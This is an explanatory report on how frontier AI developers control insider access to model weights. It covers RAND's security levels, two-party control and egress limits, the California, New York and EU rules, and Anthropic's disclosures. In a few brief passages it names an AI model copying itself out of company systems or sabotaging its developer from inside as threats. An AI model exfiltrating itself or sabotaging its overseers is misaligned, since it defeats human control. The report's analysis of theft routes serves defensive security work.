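# What frontier AI developers have disclosed about insider access to their models, 2023 to 2026

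## Insiders, model weights and the controls that limit access

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of them let the public use those models only through the company's servers, where filters screen what goes in and what comes out, and the company can close an account that it catches in misuse. Some of the company's own people have more direct access because they build the model, run it and move it between data centres. A few of them could copy it, change it or use it without the limits that customers face. Security specialists call such people insiders, a term that covers anyone with legitimate access to the developer's systems, whether an employee, a contractor, a partner's staff or an executive.

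A model's weights, the numbers that a trained model consists of, need the most protection. Finding those numbers through training is slow and expensive, but they are stored in files, and anyone who can read a file can copy it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organisation RAND (2024), compares the cost of training a model, a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, with the cost of using a finished one, less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words) generated. A thief would also need the model's architecture, or layout, but RAND considers that harder to keep secret than the weights and thinks a thief might work it out from them. Whoever obtains the weights could use the model without deployment protections such as filters and account bans, which stay on the company's servers. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude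 models, gives the loss of these protections as its reason for protecting weights.

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, who generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, ranks them among the most significant risks for weight theft. It describes foreign states recruiting staff and placing remote workers under stolen identities, which an ordinary background check may miss. A recruiter need not admit to working for a foreign state. RAND points out that the recruiter can tell an employee who wants AI to slow down that the scheme will help slow it.

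### Four powers that "access" can mean

Access to a model can take several forms. An insider may be able to copy the weights, and nobody can reliably recover a copy once it has left the developer's control. An insider may also be able to change how the model behaves for everyone, by training it further or by changing the instructions and filters around it. Some may be able to use the model internally before release, or with fewer safeguards than customers get, and so use a dangerous capability without moving any files. An administrator of the permission system can also grant access to other people or to a second account of their own.

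A control on one of these powers may not limit the others. If a company caps the data leaving its servers tightly enough to prevent theft of the weights, a researcher with an unfiltered internal model can still ask it for help with a cyberattack, because the answer is only a few kilobytes of text. If two people must approve every reading of the weight files but the rule doesn't cover writing to them, one engineer can still start a training run that changes the model's behaviour. An administrator could undermine both rules by adding a friend to the list of approvers.

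Most of the published work concerns copying. RAND's report covers only theft, copying and mimicry of weights, and puts protecting the model's integrity outside its scope, though it also recommends that sufficiently capable models have no separate internal interface that skips the usual limits or monitoring. Sella Nevo, the report's lead author, later proposed in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* a national security programme that would also cover malicious modification and sabotage. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) covers misuse by privileged staff as well as theft, and adds that internal models make insiders more dangerous by giving them powerful tools for doing damage.

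### One access request, from start to finish

A hypothetical researcher studies a model's internal workings. She needs to run her own code against the weights, and RAND notes that popular software for this kind of research gives users full access to the weights. Her request for access is therefore routine but risky. The steps below follow measures that RAND recommends, in a plausible order, though a real company's procedure may differ.

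Access controls first check an employee's role. Under the principle of least privilege, each person gets only the access their work requires, and most staff cannot request access to the weights. RAND's limits for a company that wants to withstand insider threats are 100 people who may run arbitrary code on the weights with limited output, 50 who may work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 who may make copies. Anthropic similarly distinguishes "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process weights, from "sophisticated" insiders, who have that access or can request it. Role checks do not stop a malicious insider whose role qualifies for access.

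Next she touches a hardware key, a small device that confirms her identity. RAND recommends requiring a touch for every sensitive interaction, or again after a short interval such as 60 seconds. This stops an outsider who has stolen only her password, but it can't detect whether she intends harm herself. An intruder who already controls her laptop may also be able to act just after she touches the key.

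RAND would reserve the more flexible kinds of access for people with a concrete need, so an insider who wants that access writes down why she needs it. On its own, this is the weakest step, since anyone whose job involves the weights can give a believable reason. It becomes useful later, when someone can compare her stated reason with what she did.

The next step is two-party control, which requires a second person's approval. This is the step that stops a lone insider, provided there is no way to bypass it, such as the "force submit" features and direct access to the files that RAND mentions. It can still fail if two people collude, or if the approver doesn't read the request or gives in to a superior. An honest approver may also miss the problem. RAND gives the example of code that reads a single weight by its position, which looks harmless but could be run repeatedly to collect all the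 weights. For changes to the code that guards the weights, RAND's stricter benchmark also requires a wait of at least 24 hours, so that an attacker holding two employees' devices cannot propose a change and approve it overnight.

Under RAND's rule, no one has persistent access to model weights. Permissions expire, which removes leftover access from people who change teams or forget what they can reach. Expiry does not remove a copy that someone made while they had permission.

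The system also logs what staff do. Logging doesn't block any action by itself, but it may deter staff who know about it. Logs are less reliable if the people they record can alter them, so RAND calls for logs that users can add to but not edit and, at a higher security level, for hardware that makes editing impossible.

RAND recommends that security staff review sensitive actions before they run, accepting that this may cause significant delay. Afterwards, it recommends that software flag unusual patterns while people check a sample by hand. This later review may find a theft only after the weights are gone, so the next control is meant to slow a theft enough that review can catch it before it finishes.

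### Why slow connections help

Weights are very large files, which gives defenders an advantage they lack with passwords or source code. Egress control limits what data may leave a protected computing environment, and how fast. A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), stored at two bytes each, would take up 2 terabytes. Moving it out at 10 megabytes a second would take about 2.3 days, so a thief could finish over a weekend. At 100 kilobytes a second, it would take about 231 days. *AI Security Priorities* warns that one compromised insider could remove years of research "in minutes". For a file this size, that would require an unrestricted connection carrying gigabytes a second.

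A thief could need far fewer than 231 days. Models still work decently when each weight is rounded to four bits, so RAND advises defenders to assume that a thief will do this, which shrinks the file to 500 gigabytes and the transfer time to about 58 days. RAND adds that for some designs even a quarter of the weights might carry dangerous capabilities, and copying a quarter of the compressed file over the same connection would take only about two weeks.

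RAND therefore suggests much tighter limits. For researchers running arbitrary code, it suggests limiting output to less than 1 percent of the weights' size per year, and it describes a server that would release 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, 2 terabytes would take some 570 years. RAND also raises the possibility of a monthly quota of 1 gigabyte per researcher, for perhaps 50 accounts. The total grows with the number of accounts, so for the model in this example those quotas would allow 600 gigabytes a year, or 30 percent of the weights. Fifty colluding researchers could copy out the four-bit version in ten months.

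RAND's experts disagreed strongly about output limits. Some called them an incredibly useful tool that need not hamper legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and badly disruptive. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had put "preliminary" egress limits in place, but its announcement did not specify the rate.

Egress control also works only if it covers every copy of the weights. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, said researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own hardware and laptops. A person can also bypass network limits by carrying a disk out of a building. Companies have good reasons to move whole models, for instance to open a new data centre, so somebody must have the authority to lift the limit. RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information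 security officer, approve each such copy.

### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

Several developers describe their security using RAND's terms or similar ones. RAND's report lists 38 ways to steal weights and sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5). Each security level (SL1 to SL5) is the protection a system would need against the matching class of attacker, and includes everything in the levels below it.

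| Level | Attackers it should stop | RAND's yardstick for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person with some limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professionals (OC2) | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money and skill but significant access |
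| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | 1,000 specialists, years, up to $1 billion, with state resources |

SL3 is the first of RAND's security levels to cover insiders. RAND explicitly excludes them from SL2, even though they are among the biggest risks to a system at that level, so a developer that claims SL2 is not claiming to be protected against its own staff. RAND grouped insiders with criminal gangs in SL3 because defending against either costs about the same, but it acknowledges that the measures only partly overlap. A company could therefore adopt many of the measures against gangs, describe itself as close to SL3, and still have done little to guard against a senior researcher.

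Besides the access rules in the researcher's case, SL3 calls for an insider-risk program: background checks for all employees, extensive screening every six months for those who can access the weights, and training in how to report suspicious behaviour. It also calls for outside testers to receive real employee credentials and try to do what an insider could. SL4 adds a vetting scheme modelled on the one the US military uses for people who handle nuclear weapons, and a way for staff to report suspected illegitimate access outside the company if a senior official is involved. At SL5, nobody may work with the system alone. RAND judged SL5 out of reach in 2024 and thought reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

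The levels are based on expert judgement, and RAND reports where the experts disagreed. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, disagreed about details of SL3, and disagreed more deeply about the top two levels. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of authorised people falls to the low tens, while others thought such a deep cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND says its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so no company can be "SL3 certified" based on the report.

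RAND revised the report in June 2024, but only to add acknowledgments, fix formatting and extend its catalogue of attacks. A larger follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), came out in July 2026. They applied the same method to research know-how, which bandwidth limits cannot protect because an insider can memorize it. They reprint the attacker classes and the five levels, rename the original scale "weight security levels" (WSL1 to WSL5), and say that their work extends the 2024 framework without replacing it. The Security Level 5 Taskforce at the Institute for Security and Technology is working with more than 50 participants, including AI company decision-makers, on a standard for SL5 that includes insider security.

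### Four grades of evidence

Outsiders can rarely see these controls at work, so they rely on what companies publish and what others manage to check. It helps to sort this material into four grades.

Developers disclose both stated practices, which are controls they claim operate now, and stated plans for the future, sometimes within a few lines of each other. Anthropic, for example, writes that "we have implemented" early egress limits, and then that "over time, we expect" limits low enough to make undetected theft very difficult. Some plans are also conditional. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an outside scoring of company policies, quotes a developer that will compartmentalise access to its models "if and when we observe evidence" that the models have become proficient in certain dangerous areas. The developer has not committed to compartmentalising access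 before its own tests show that proficiency.

The value of an outside check depends on what was examined. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found weight security in 11 of 12 published safety frameworks, the documents in which developers set out how they will handle severe risks. The paper shows what the policies contain but not whether anyone follows them, which a tester with an employee's credentials might establish. METR also defines weight security as keeping out "unauthorized actors", whereas an insider is by definition authorised.

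The last grade covers developers that disclose nothing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some developers commit to securing weights against insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. Silence is weak evidence of either good or poor security, because RAND advises companies to treat the details of their weight security as sensitive from SL4 upwards. A developer that publishes nothing may be following that advice or may have nothing to publish.

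## What governments have asked developers to disclose

Governments prompted much of the public record on insider access, first through voluntary pledges, beginning in 2023, and later through laws. The later texts draw heavily on the earlier ones and on policies companies had already written.

### The voluntary requests of 2023

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight commitments from seven companies, which EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the third commitment, published in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies agreed to limit access to unreleased model weights to people "whose job function requires it", to set up "a robust insider threat detection program", and to keep the weights in a suitably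 secure environment. In the previous section's terms, they promised least privilege and part of an insider-risk program.

The promise required each company's detection program only to be consistent with the protection it already gave its most valuable trade secrets, so a company with weak protection for those secrets could protect its weights just as weakly. The promise applied only to models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and others already released. It also did not require companies to describe these controls. They agreed to publish reports on their models' abilities, limits and safety testing, but those reports did not have to include who could access the weights.

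The companies face no penalty for breaking the commitments. They intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and it's unclear whether a state law such as California's would count.

Ahead of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies and gave them a list of topics to address, including securing model weights. Several companies posted replies before the summit. The request had no legal force, but later American state laws work in much the same way. The government picks the topics, and each company writes and publishes its own policy on them.

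### California's SB 53

Before SB 53, California considered a stronger bill, SB 1047, meant to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and then convened a group of experts to propose a framework for regulating those models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates.

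Such a company must write, follow and publish a "frontier AI framework" that covers ten topics. The seventh, in the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is how the company protects the weights of unreleased models against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". Because "unauthorized" describes the act, the duty covers employees who are allowed to work with the weights but copy or change them without permission. It doesn't cover an employee who uses an unfiltered internal model to do harm. The tenth topic, risk from internal use, might cover that, although the law's only example there is a model that gets around its overseers.

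SB 53 requires a description of these practices but sets no minimum for them. A company could address the seventh topic in a paragraph. It must then follow what it wrote, or face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state attorney general can seek. This gives companies a reason to be vague. If a developer promises two approvals for every copy of the weights, the attorney general has grounds to seek a penalty when one engineer makes a copy alone, while a promise of "appropriate" controls is much harder to break. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, except those made reasonably and in good faith.

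Under SB 53, developers may redact what they need to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The law does not require them to send that version to the state. The state receives summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but these summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests.

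The incident rules have a large gap in their coverage of insiders. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but unauthorised access to model weights, or their modification or theft, counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If an engineer copied an entire model and sold it, the company would not have to report the theft on that ground unless it led to someone's death or injury.

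Executives appear only in the whistleblower rules. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel for reports of catastrophic danger or violations of the law. They must share those reports with officers and directors every quarter, except with an officer or director whom the report accuses. The channel is for "covered employees", people whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An infrastructure engineer who sees a senior executive bypass an access rule may not qualify, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

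SB 53 was still law in October 2026, when the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* compared it with laws in New York and Illinois. California's first annual summary of reported incidents, with names removed, is due from January 2027.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York passed a tougher law and then cut it back. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Cooley, traces most of the changes to California's SB 53.

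The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same clause on weights as California's law, word for word, but introduces it differently. A developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. A regulator could cite "in detail" to reject a one-paragraph answer. However, New York permits the same redactions as California, including anything necessary to protect the developer's cybersecurity, which could cover most of the detail about insider controls.

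Two of the provisions deleted from the amended act bear directly on insiders. As Cooley explains, the original act required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the report. That audit could have shown whether a company was following its own access rules. The original act also protected employees, contractors and corporate officers from retaliation for reporting safety concerns.

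In other ways New York is now stricter than California. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, although the injury condition for stolen weights is the same. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Privately held developers must tell the state who owns 5 percent or more of the company. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules, and the act specifically allows it to consider requiring developers to submit their frameworks.

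Two bills in the New York State Senate would go further. State Senator Gounardes introduced *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) in May. It would have the office set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028. The other bill would bring back a yearly outside check on whether developers follow their frameworks, and would have the verifier examine their redactions too. Examining redactions would close a gap in both state laws, under which nobody outside the company routinely compares the published version with the full one.

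The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and in late 2026 the state was still setting up enforcement. Spangler reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) that the state's AI oversight office had only just begun hiring in September. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the office opened its registration portal on 10 November and that Illinois's law, SB 315, starts in 2027. A week after the portal opened, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

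### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's rules are far more specific about controls. The AI Act is binding and requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the leading Chinese developers are not on the list, so if they offer such models in the EU, they must show compliance with the Act another way.

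The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) defines insider threats more broadly than any of the American texts. Its examples include "senior management", senior researchers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies who have infiltrated the company, and an AI model that copies itself out of the company's systems. It also counts accidental leaks. Each signatory must set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop, which must include insiders. The outside attackers it must name closely match the criminal gangs in RAND's SL3.

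An appendix lists the measures. For unreleased weights, signatories keep a register of every device and location that stores a copy, which would address the problem of researchers keeping weights on their laptops. They set up alerts for copying to devices the company doesn't manage, encrypt weights in storage and transit, and decrypt them only into temporary memory. They also restrict entry to data centres and inspect the sites for unauthorised people and devices.

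Interface access is the ability of software and people to reach the weights while a model is in use. Under the Code, signatories authorise only those that need this access and recheck the list at least every six months. They review the software for leaks and harden it with measures such as limits on the rate of output, a form of egress control. They also limit how many people can reach the weights without those protections, though the Code, unlike RAND, gives no figure.

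The **insider threat** items start with background checks on employees and contractors who can read or change the weights, or might reasonably gain that access, and on administrators of the systems that manage permissions. The other items are training staff to recognise and report insider threats, isolating models so that they can't copy themselves out, and checking training data for tampering.

Under **security assurance**, signatories carry out frequent simulated attacks, run "periodic personnel integrity testing" (which the Code doesn't define), monitor networks and devices for suspicious activity, and keep a team to respond. The Code calls for independent outside security reviews where a company's own expertise is inadequate, which the company initially judges for itself.

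The listed measures include neither two-party control nor permissions that expire automatically. A signatory could adopt every measure and still let one authorised engineer copy the weights without a second person's approval. Signatories may also replace most of the measures with others that achieve the same objective, and may phase measures in as their models become more capable. A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than one that anybody can download.

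The Code requires signatories to disclose much more to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, than to the public. The Office receives each signatory's unredacted framework and a report on each model, redacted only where national security law requires it. The report describes every security measure in place, explains how these meet the Security Goal, and justifies any departure from the appendix. The public gets only a summary, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The Office may therefore hold a detailed account of a company's insider controls even if the company's public framework has two sentences on them, which is another reason not to infer much from what a company leaves out publicly.

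The Code also covers theft better than the state laws do. It lists the removal of weights by an unauthorised actor as a serious cybersecurity breach. Signatories must report such a breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, whether or not anyone was injured.

The AI Act's duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Code is voluntary, so fines apply only to breaches of the Act.

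### The four texts compared

| | White House commitments | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts as an insider | Not defined | Internal "parties", not defined | Internal "parties", not defined | People, AI models and AI systems with access to sensitive resources |
| Two-party control named? | No | No | No | No |
| Executives mentioned? | No | Only in whistleblower rules | No, though major owners must be disclosed | Yes, "senior management" as a possible insider threat |
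| Outside check on insider controls | None | No audit required | No audit required | AI Office sees full documents; outside review if in-house expertise is inadequate |
| Maximum penalty | None | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | July 2023, voluntary | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |

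These shared origins probably explain much of the similarity between companies' frameworks. California's legislators noted that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, and wrote that practice into law. New York copied California, and most of the large American developers signed the same European appendix. Developers may also freely copy a template, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the EU Code and secondarily on METR's own survey of company policies. According to METR's summary, the template has ready-made entries for encrypting weights, "limiting unmonitored internal access" to them and mitigating insider threats.

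When two companies both promise to protect unreleased weights from insiders, they may only be answering the same question on the same form, so their shared wording is poor evidence that their controls are alike. Details that a company chooses to disclose are better evidence. None of these rules requires it to publish, for example, how many people can access the weights, who has to approve a copy or how fast data can leave.

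## Anthropic's two-party control and the insiders it leaves out of scope

In May 2025, before the binding rules of California, New York or the EU applied, Anthropic published the steps its employees must take to access model weights. The most important is two-party control, which Anthropic had been recommending to the whole industry since 2023. Eight days before publishing these steps, Anthropic narrowed its security standard and no longer claimed to be well protected against the employees who go through them.

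### From a recommendation to a working control

Anthropic published *Frontier Model Security*, a short blog post, on 25 July 2023, four days after the White House announced its voluntary commitments. The post recommends two-party control for every system involved in building, hosting or deploying frontier models. Nobody would have lasting access to critical production systems, and every request for temporary access would need a business reason. Anthropic compared the control to a vault that opens only with two people's keys. It noted that major technology companies already worked this way, partly to reduce insider risk, and argued that young AI companies could do so without a large company's resources. It also suggested that governments make the practice a condition of their contracts with AI companies and cloud providers.

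Anthropic wrote only that it "is implementing" two-party controls on its own systems, which doesn't indicate how much of the work was done. It still relied on the post when the British government asked AI companies how they secured their weights. Its reply, *Security controls including securing model weights*, is a few sentences long and refers the reader back to the post.

That September, Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023). It sorted precautions into AI Safety Levels (ASL), which get stricter as models get more dangerous. For ASL-2, which applied to its models at the time, Anthropic repeated its White House promises on weight access and insider threats. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of being able to replicate on their own. Anthropic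 aimed to secure those models so that non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal them and theft would be expensive for a state. The ASL-3 measures included multi-party controls within the insider threat program. They also included controls on employees' own use of the models, because Anthropic counted misuse by "compromised or malicious" staff as a deployment risk.

Anthropic removed most of these specifics when it revised the policy in October 2024. In the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company explains that it preferred to set the standard it must meet and keep its choice of measures flexible. It moved two-party control to a separate list of plans, which Anthropic (2026) still keeps on the policy's update page and labels "non-binding". The list describes almost exactly the procedure that Anthropic announced in May 2025. It also includes clearance levels,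 research tools that give no direct access to weights, simulated insider attacks, and decoys such as fake model weights. Anthropic said that many of the measures were already in place but did not say which ones, so an outsider could not tell whether two-party control was running.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) removed that doubt by describing two-party control as implemented. It also refers to the control's "continued use", so the control was probably running before the report came out. Anthropic has not published a start date.

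### How an employee reaches the weights

The report accompanied the launch of Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Anthropic had not established that the model needed ASL-3 protection, but its policy required the standard because the company could not rule out that need.

Any employee who needs access to model weights must first authenticate with a physical security key and give a justification. A second person must then authorize the access at the time of the request, so earlier approvals don't count. The permission expires automatically after a limited period. Software enforces the procedure, which makes it harder to skip than a written rule.

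These are nearly the same steps that RAND recommended, and Anthropic's wording, "any employee", contains no exception for rank. But Anthropic does not state how long a permission lasts, how many people can ask for one, who may approve it, or whether the approver has to read the code that the applicant wants to run. These details determine how easily someone could defeat the rule. Anthropic describes the approval as "peer review", which suggests that a colleague can give it. A colleague may understand the work better than a security officer would, but may also be the applicant's friend or want the applicant to approve a request in return.

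Anthropic says two-party control makes an attacker who compromises one user's account less likely to get the weights. This reasoning is sound, because the attacker would still have to fool a second engineer. The control also hinders an engineer who decides to steal the weights herself, but Anthropic makes no claim about how well it would stop her.

The control also covers less than Anthropic recommended in 2023. In its blog post, Anthropic called for two-party control over all the systems used to build and run frontier models, but the control it described in 2025 concerns access to weights. Of the four powers an insider might have, this control clearly limits copying. It may also limit some changes to a model, since further training requires working with the weights, but Anthropic does not say so in the report. Anthropic also does not describe there how employees use models internally with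 fewer safeguards, although the policy's deployment standards are supposed to cover internal users as well as customers. The report does not identify who controls the list of people allowed to approve requests.

### Code changes, egress limits and monitoring

Someone who can't get approval to read the weights might try to change the software that protects them. Anthropic therefore added rules for the code repositories that contain model weights and security infrastructure. Some changes need extra reviews, particular teams own the most critical parts, and every change must have a cryptographic signature that ties it to the holder of a key.

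Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files, and to speed up re-review when an approved change gets small edits. A well-known way to get around review is to have a harmless change approved and then amend it, so a weak second review would undo much of the value of the first. Anthropic writes that Claude "augments" its review, but does not specify whether a change can go through without a person looking at the final version.

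An insider with approved access still faces egress limits, which restrict how much data can leave the network. Anthropic describes these as more experimental than the other controls it highlights, which follow practices that security-conscious companies already use. Unusually heavy outbound traffic can reveal a theft in progress, and security systems can then block the traffic. Anthropic reports that building the limits also forced it to find out how data was leaving its systems, which helped its detection work more generally. It adds that it may eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

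This limit may be the most valuable part of the report for protecting against insiders. Two-party control does little against someone who has persuaded a colleague to approve a request, but a low enough limit would slow that person as much as a hacker. Its protection depends on the undisclosed rate and on whether the people who can request access to weights can also get the limit lifted.

Anthropic keeps security logs in one central place, analyses them automatically and raises alerts about suspicious activity. It also sets decoys for intruders. It treats monitoring access to the weights as a key task, and argues that two-party control makes this easier by leaving fewer accesses to watch. This is plausible, because if every legitimate access has a named applicant, a reason and an end time, any other access stands out. Anthropic does not disclose in the report how long it keeps the logs, whether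 the people recorded in them can edit them, or who reads the justifications afterwards.

### Staff, audits and exceptions

Anthropic had expected ASL-3 security to require 5 to 10 percent of its employees. In May 2025, 5.2 percent worked in security and "security-adjacent" roles, just within that range. The figure is more concrete than most of what AI companies publish about security, but it measures only effort. It does not show how many of these employees work on insider risk, or what counts as security-adjacent.

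The audits are better evidence because they involve people outside Anthropic. Outside auditors examined an early design of the ASL-3 controls and, in Anthropic's words, "revealed important suggestions" for improving it. The report does not name the auditors or include their findings. Anthropic also holds several security certifications that required audits, including SOC 2 Type 2, for which an auditor tests whether a company's chosen controls worked over a period of months. Such a certification shows that a security program exists and operates, but it does not test whether an engineer with access to Claude's weights could steal them.

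To meet the standard, Anthropic only had to "develop plans" to audit its security program, not complete the audits. The plans were expected to include outside validation, sample checks of whether controls work, and tests by expert attackers. Anthropic separately promised an outside review, about once a year, of whether it follows the policy. That review would cover procedure and not "substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic wrote the required report on its safeguards without judging whether the safeguards work.

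Anthropic ends the security section with a list of planned improvements, starting with "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls". It also wanted better metrics to ensure that exceptions are resolved on time. Large companies always have some exceptions, such as an old system that cannot support a new rule, or an emergency route for engineers when a service fails at night. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing its exceptions, but it did not say how many there were or whether any affected access to weights. An outsider can reasonably conclude that the procedure existed on 22 May 2025, but not that every route to the weights went through it.

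### The footnote of 14 May 2025

The policy's ASL-3 Security Standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal model weights by attackers including hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, state programs that use untargeted techniques, and "internal employees". A footnote to "internal employees" excludes some insiders. In March 2025 it excluded only a narrow class of them, and Anthropic rewrote it on 14 May.

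| | 31 March 2025 | 14 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic promised | "robust insider risk controls to mitigate most insider risk" | "robust controls to mitigate basic insider risk" |
| Whom it put out of scope | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" |
| Basic insider | No definition | Has neither lasting nor temporary access to "systems that process model weights" |
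| Sophisticated insider | No definition | Has lasting access to those systems, or can request temporary access |
| Further work promised | Better protection as part of preparing for ASL-4 | Better protection as part of preparing for "higher security levels" |

Under the old footnote, an insider was out of scope only if a foreign state had compromised them and they were also highly sophisticated. The new footnote joins the two conditions with "or", so either is enough. An engineer with access to the weights who planned to sell them for money, with no state involved, was therefore in scope on 13 May but not on 14 May.

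The name "sophisticated" is misleading, because insiders belong to this group if they can request access to the right systems, whatever their skill. A new hire who knows little about security can therefore qualify, while a skilled hacker in the finance department who can't request that access counts as a basic insider.

Anthropic calls the change a "minor revision" on its update page. Whether it was minor depends largely on how many people can request access, which Anthropic has never published. If twenty people can, the old promise still covers nearly everyone, but if most of the technical staff can, the new footnote excludes most of the employees with a realistic chance of stealing a model.

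Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's change log. ASL-3 protects mainly against a model that could help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic argued that this danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It considered this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that reliably defeats the safeguards, than through theft. It judged that the relatively few employees capable of theft do not change the risk much. The standard also applies to models that could fully automate the work of a junior Anthropic researcher. For those models, Anthropic argued that the main danger is an AI system sabotaging the company from inside, which doesn't depend on stolen weights.

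The argument about weapons has some merit. An outsider who finds a universal jailbreak can post it online in minutes, and thousands of people can try it, whereas few people have both the access needed to steal a frontier model and the willingness to commit a serious crime. But their small number matters less because a single theft can also reach many people, if the thief or a later buyer posts the weights online. Anthropic can patch a jailbreak but could not undo such a release. In its own report, Anthropic gives this kind of unguarded, lasting access as the reason for protecting weights.

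The argument about automated research is weaker. A rival or a hostile government could use a stolen model to speed up its own AI research, even if sabotage by the model may well be the more pressing danger. Anthropic evidently saw some value in preventing theft at that level of capability, because it required the ASL-3 Security Standard there too. Its reasoning doesn't explain why it should protect such a model from criminals but doesn't have to claim protection against its own engineers.

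Anthropic lowered the standard eight days before activating it, possibly because it had found that it could not meet the old version, though nothing public proves this. Preparing the report would also have made the company look closely at whom the standard covered, and it may have found the old wording broader than it had intended. Anthropic published the new text with its reasons and a marked-up comparison, and in principle the policy requires the board to approve any change. Still, the public has only Anthropic's word that it would have met the standard as it stood on 13 May, and Anthropic has not published a detailed account of where it would have fallen short.

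### A control without a claim

Anthropic's two-party control covers employees who request temporary access to model weights. Under the footnote, anyone who can make that request counts as a sophisticated insider, a group outside the standard's scope. The standard therefore does not require Anthropic to be highly protected against anyone who can use the procedure.

The hypothetical researcher who studies a model's internal workings is already out of scope because she can file a request. The colleague who approves it probably is too. The second approval, the expiry and the egress limits all make it more likely that Anthropic would stop her if she tried to steal the weights, but Anthropic has not claimed that these measures are good enough. It does claim strong protection against an employee in the sales department who can't file a request.

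Anthropic says it uses two-party control, so the footnote does not mean that it has no defence against its engineers, but the report's overall conclusion does not cover those engineers. When Anthropic announced the activation, it listed "mitigations against more sophisticated insider threats" among the things it would keep improving, which implies that it already had some and did not consider them finished.

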